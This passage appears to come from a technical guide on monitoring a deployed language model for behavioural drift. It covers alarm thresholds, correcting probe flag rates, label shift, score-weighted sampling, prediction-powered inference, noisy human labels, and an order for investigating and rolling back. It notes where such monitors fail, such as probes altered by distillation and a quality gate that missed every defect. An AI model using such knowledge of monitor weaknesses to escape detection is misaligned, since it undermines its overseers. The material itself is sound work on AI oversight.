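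The scores that set off an alarm also tend to exaggerate the shift. If a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 crosses its limit m batches after it was last at 0, those batches must have averaged more than 0.5 + 5/m. For ten batches, the average must be above 1.0, so an operator who used them to estimate prevalence would get more than 1% even if the alarm were false. The operator should therefore estimate prevalence from conversations that arrive after the alarm.

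### Correcting the flag rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review it. Flags come from affected conversations at the true-positive rate (TPR) and from unaffected ones at the false-positive rate (FPR):

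flag rate = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR

Solving for p gives

prevalence = (flag rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

In the running example, the flag rate after the drift is 1.082%, the TPR is 9.2% and the FPR is 1%. The formula gives 0.082/8.2, or 1%, which is the true prevalence.

The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect test but 0.082 here, so dividing by it multiplies any error by about 12. One day's flag rate varies by chance by about 0.033 percentage points, which gives the estimated prevalence a standard error of 0.4 points. Dividing the rise in the average score by the separation d instead gives a slightly more precise estimate, with a standard error of 0.32 points.

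A change in the false-positive rate (FPR) is a more serious problem, because extra traffic doesn't reduce the error it causes. Suppose there is no drift, but the FPR has risen from 1.0% to 1.1% for one of the harmless reasons described earlier. The formula then gives a prevalence of (1.1 − 1.0)/8.2, or 1.2%. If the drift is real but the FPR falls to 0.9%, the estimate is −0.2%. Edwards and colleagues explain that impossible values like this arise when the assumed error rates don't fit the observed rate. But with a standard error of 0.4 points, a slightly negative estimate could also be due to chance.

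An outdated true-positive rate is less dangerous. If an update halved it to 4.6%, the formula would give 0.44% instead of 1%, but it would still give zero when there was no drift.

Estimating the prevalence precisely requires measuring the FPR on many unaffected texts. With 10,000 such texts, uncertainty in the FPR alone gives the prevalence estimate a standard error of 1.2 points. Reducing that to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million texts, or 15 days of clean traffic. Edwards and colleagues show the same problem in a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, where 5.3% of rapid HIV tests were positive. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, mostly because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people.

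*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers, and proposes a way to split the calibration labels between the two classes that shortens the confidence interval. In the running example, the best split is about 34 unaffected texts for each affected one.

The correction fails completely when J is zero, because the flag rate is then the same at every prevalence. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The language model that graded the conversations often described such defects in its notes, but the developers had not connected its grades to the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

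### What has to stay the same

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that only p changes, while the scores of affected and unaffected conversations keep their distributions F1 and F0. Machine-learning researchers call this label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a hypothetical pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of chest X-rays for months and then 5% in January. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both seasons, more of the patients must have it in January.

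Their method, black-box shift estimation, extends the correction to any number of classes. From old labelled data, the operator measures how often the classifier gives each output for each true class and writes these rates as a matrix C. If q lists the shares of each output in new traffic and π the unknown shares of each class, then

q = C·π

and inverting C gives π. With two classes this is the Rogan-Gladen formula. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but its outputs must differ enough between classes for C to have an inverse. The error grows as C gets closer to having none, just as it does when J approaches zero.

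The matrix form can separate drift from an increase in a harmless topic that the operator already knows scores high. Suppose harmless security questions score a full standard deviation higher than other harmless traffic, so the probe flags 9.2% of them. A flag rate of 1.082% could then mean either 1% drift or that security questions make up an extra 1% of traffic. A topic classifier that marks 90% of security questions and 5% of everything else can help distinguish the two. If the marked share rises from 5% to 5.85%, security questions account for all the extra flags. If it stays at 5%, the estimate is 1% drift, provided that the drift doesn't fall mainly on security questions.

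But the assumption is more doubtful for a probe than for the X-ray classifier. X-rays don't depend on the classifier, but a probe's inputs are the monitored model's activations, so updating that model can change F0 and F1 as well as p. In Tsatsos's experiments, distillation raised the share of alarming but harmless prompts that the old probes flagged, even though the prompts were the same.

Reusing error rates across models can reverse a conclusion. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a language-model judge to compare two models' accuracy on biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one comparison that shared error rates between models, the corrected estimate of the difference was negative with high confidence, although the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately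 for each model before trusting such a comparison. Measuring it requires new labels for the new model.

### Reading a random sample

Labels from live conversations remove the need to assume anything about the probe. If reviewers read 1,000 random conversations and 1% are affected, the standard error is

√(0.01 × 0.99/1,000) ≈ 0.0031

or about 0.3 percentage points. That is as precise as the estimate from 100,000 probe scores, so one accurate label is worth about 100 scores from this weak probe. At the five minutes per conversation assumed earlier, the reading takes 83 hours.

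A smaller sample is enough to check for the running example's drift. If 1% of conversations were affected, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Reading 300 conversations takes 25 hours, and finding no affected ones would make a prevalence of 1% or more unlikely, though 0.1% would remain quite possible.

Reading only flagged conversations is more efficient, but it again requires assuming that the TPR is still 9.2%. Among 300 flagged conversations, reviewers would find about 26 that are affected, or 8.5%. Multiplying that share by the flag rate and dividing by the TPR gives a prevalence of 1%, with a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. This estimate no longer depends on the FPR, because reviewers have removed the false positives. Without the TPR, reviewers could conclude only that at least 0.09% of all conversations are affected.

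### Sampling by score

Without this assumption, the operator can still sample high-scoring conversations more often, as long as every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The operator then weights each affected conversation in the sample by 1 divided by its chance of selection, so one with a 10% chance counts as ten conversations and one with a 0.1% chance counts as a thousand.

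*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest runs every day. It samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, and a small constant ensures that low-scoring posts can still be selected. A language model labels the sample, with human checks. Using the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample 6- to 11-fold compared with sampling by views alone.

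When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score worse in a simulation, the confidence interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. A deteriorating score therefore makes this estimate less precise, whereas it biases the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Relying too heavily on the score also reduces precision. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because a few violating posts with low scores then received very large weights.

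In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) propose labelling the cases a classifier is least certain about. In the running example, these are mostly the highest-scoring conversations, because even a conversation that scores 4 is more likely to be unaffected than affected. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the resulting estimates very noisy. With 1,000 labels and d = 1, even the best sampling probabilities reduce the standard error only from 0.31 to 0.28 points. With d = 2, they would reduce it to 0.19.

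### Correcting cheap predictions with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference uses predictions for all the traffic and labels for a random part of it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

(average prediction on all unlabelled items) − (average of prediction minus label on the labelled items)

The second average estimates the predictions' bias, so subtracting it removes that bias however bad the predictions are. The variance is approximately

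Var(prediction − label)/n + Var(prediction)/N

for n labelled and N unlabelled items. With N in the tens of thousands, almost all the uncertainty comes from the first term, which is small if predictions and labels usually agree.

In the running example, the flags agree with the labels too rarely to help. Using them as predictions alongside 1,000 labels gives a standard error of 0.44 points, worse than the 0.31 from the labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids most of this problem by multiplying the predictions by a factor λ chosen to reduce the variance. But the probe score's correlation with the label is only 0.1, so even the best λ reduces the variance by 1%. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ can also do worse than the labels alone. For normally distributed data and n labels, it helps only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2), which is also about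 0.1 for 100 labels.

Suppose instead that a stronger classifier, a language model, classifies all 100,000 conversations, catching 90% of the affected ones and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Combining its classifications with 1,000 human labels reduces the standard error to 0.14 points, the same as about 5,000 human labels alone would give. The next table compares the methods for one day of the invented traffic.

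| Method | Human labels | Standard error, in percentage points | What must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate with Rogan-Gladen | 0 | 0.40 | TPR and FPR |
| Rise in the average score, divided by d | 0 | 0.32 | Baseline average and d |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.31 | Labels |
| Sample by score, at best | 1,000 | 0.28 | Labels |
| Random sample plus language-model verdicts | 1,000 | 0.14 | Labels |
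| Sample of flags only | 300 | 0.19 | Labels and TPR |

### Monitoring the harm itself

A team that can read 50 conversations a day could read random ones even when there is no alarm. If 0.07% of conversations were affected before an update, reading 50 random ones a day would find a case about once a month. At a prevalence of 1%, it would find one every two days. Random reading detects a change more slowly than the CUSUM on scores, but it isn't affected when scores shift without a change in prevalence.

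In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a sequential method for labelled data. They argued that a monitor should ignore benign changes and raise an alarm only when a measure of harm, such as the error rate, has clearly worsened. Zhang, Cai and colleagues extended this approach to use unlabelled data as well in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). Their method makes a prediction-powered estimate of the risk at each step and keeps a running average. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on this average exceeds an upper bound on the original risk by more than a tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so frequent checks don't increase the chance of a false alarm.

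They tested the method on a small model that answered exam questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using labels alone. When GPT-4.1 supplied the predictions and the method used an adjustable weight like λ, the alarm came at about step 450. These gains are modest. In most experiments, they allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

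An average taken since launch responds slowly to late drift because it includes all the earlier traffic. If the prevalence rises from 0 to 1% after 100 days and the tolerance is 0.5 points, the average doesn't exceed the tolerance for another 100 days. An operator could shorten this delay by restarting the monitor at each update. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, shows a similar lag with 100 machine-judged conversations a week, 20 of which people also label. The simulated rate of hallucinations starts to climb from 28% after week 15, and the monitor raises its alarm in week 38, when the rate is about 55%. In 50 weeks without drift, computing a new confidence interval each week gave four false alarms, while the monitor gave none.

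### When the labels are wrong

None of these methods can correct errors in the labels. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 1% of unaffected conversations as affected. A sample of 1,000 would then suggest a prevalence of 2% if the drift had occurred and 1% if it had not, so the labels would seem to confirm a false alarm.

Such mistakes are most likely in the conversations that a probe ranks highest, because many of these sound alarming but are harmless. *From Alarms to Probabilities* applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to human reviews of industrial vibration recordings. The reviewers' false-positive rate was 58% in a blind test on hard cases, while the assumed range for easier groups was 5% to 10%. The paper therefore corrects each group separately.

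Rechecking every positive is quick when positives are rare. In the sample of 1,000, rereading the roughly 20 positive conversations takes less than two hours. Reviewers can also read conversations from before and after the suspected change mixed together, with the dates hidden, so that a constant error rate raises both estimates about equally.

Rereading only the positives leaves missed cases uncorrected. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have two people label the whole sample and an expert decide the correct labels for a random part of it. Items the two people disagree on can be more likely to go to the expert, but every item must have a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. The expert's labels are used to correct the ordinary labels, which are then used to correct the automated scores. In their experiments, this reduced the typical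 error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, when the ordinary labels were informative.

### An order of investigation

The operator should start with the easiest checks. One is to rescore a few hundred saved conversations with the saved model and compare the results with the original scores. If they match apart from small numerical differences, the probe's weights, layer and averaging rule haven't changed. Counting the records for each day and customer also shows whether part of the traffic is missing. The operator can then check whether anyone changed the model's weights, system prompt, tools or sampling settings near the estimated start of the shift. Unchanged weights rule out drift in the model itself. Pinterest's system stores each sample with its labels and the versions that produced them, so Dobi and colleagues can trace a change with a database query.

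Comparing segments of the traffic, such as topics, languages or customer groups, is the second step because it uses scores the operator already has. If the average score rose overall but not within any segment, a change in the traffic mix explains the alarm. If it rose in only one segment, the operator knows where to look first. If it rose in every segment, a change in their sizes can't be the only cause, but the requests within each may also have changed.

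Third, the operator runs reference prompts through the old and new models. If the scores clearly differ, the update changed them, though it may not have done harm. If they don't, the update probably caused no general shift, and the operator can look for a narrower one by replaying first messages from the segments where the scores rose.

Asking people to label a new random sample, along with one from before the change, is worthwhile only after that. The labels give the prevalence and, if reviewers also record severity, an estimate of the harm. If no conversations in the sample are affected, visible misbehaviour isn't common, but reviewers who see only the text can't rule out a change in the model's internal state. In Kaplan's experiments, a model's readings shifted long before the answers it gave with reasoning on did. The operator could test for such a change by repeating the behavioural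 evaluation with reasoning off.

Whether to roll back depends on how severe the behaviour is as well as how many conversations it affects. In the running example, each day of investigation exposes users to another 1,000 affected conversations. If the suspected behaviour could cause serious injury and the old version is still available, the operator should roll back as soon as results on the reference prompts suggest that the update is the cause, without waiting for the labels. If the behaviour is mild, the operator can reasonably keep the new version running during further evaluation, or switch off the affected feature. A rollback won't help if the old model behaves just as badly on the new traffic, so the operator should replay the first messages from some affected conversations through the old model before relying on a rollback.
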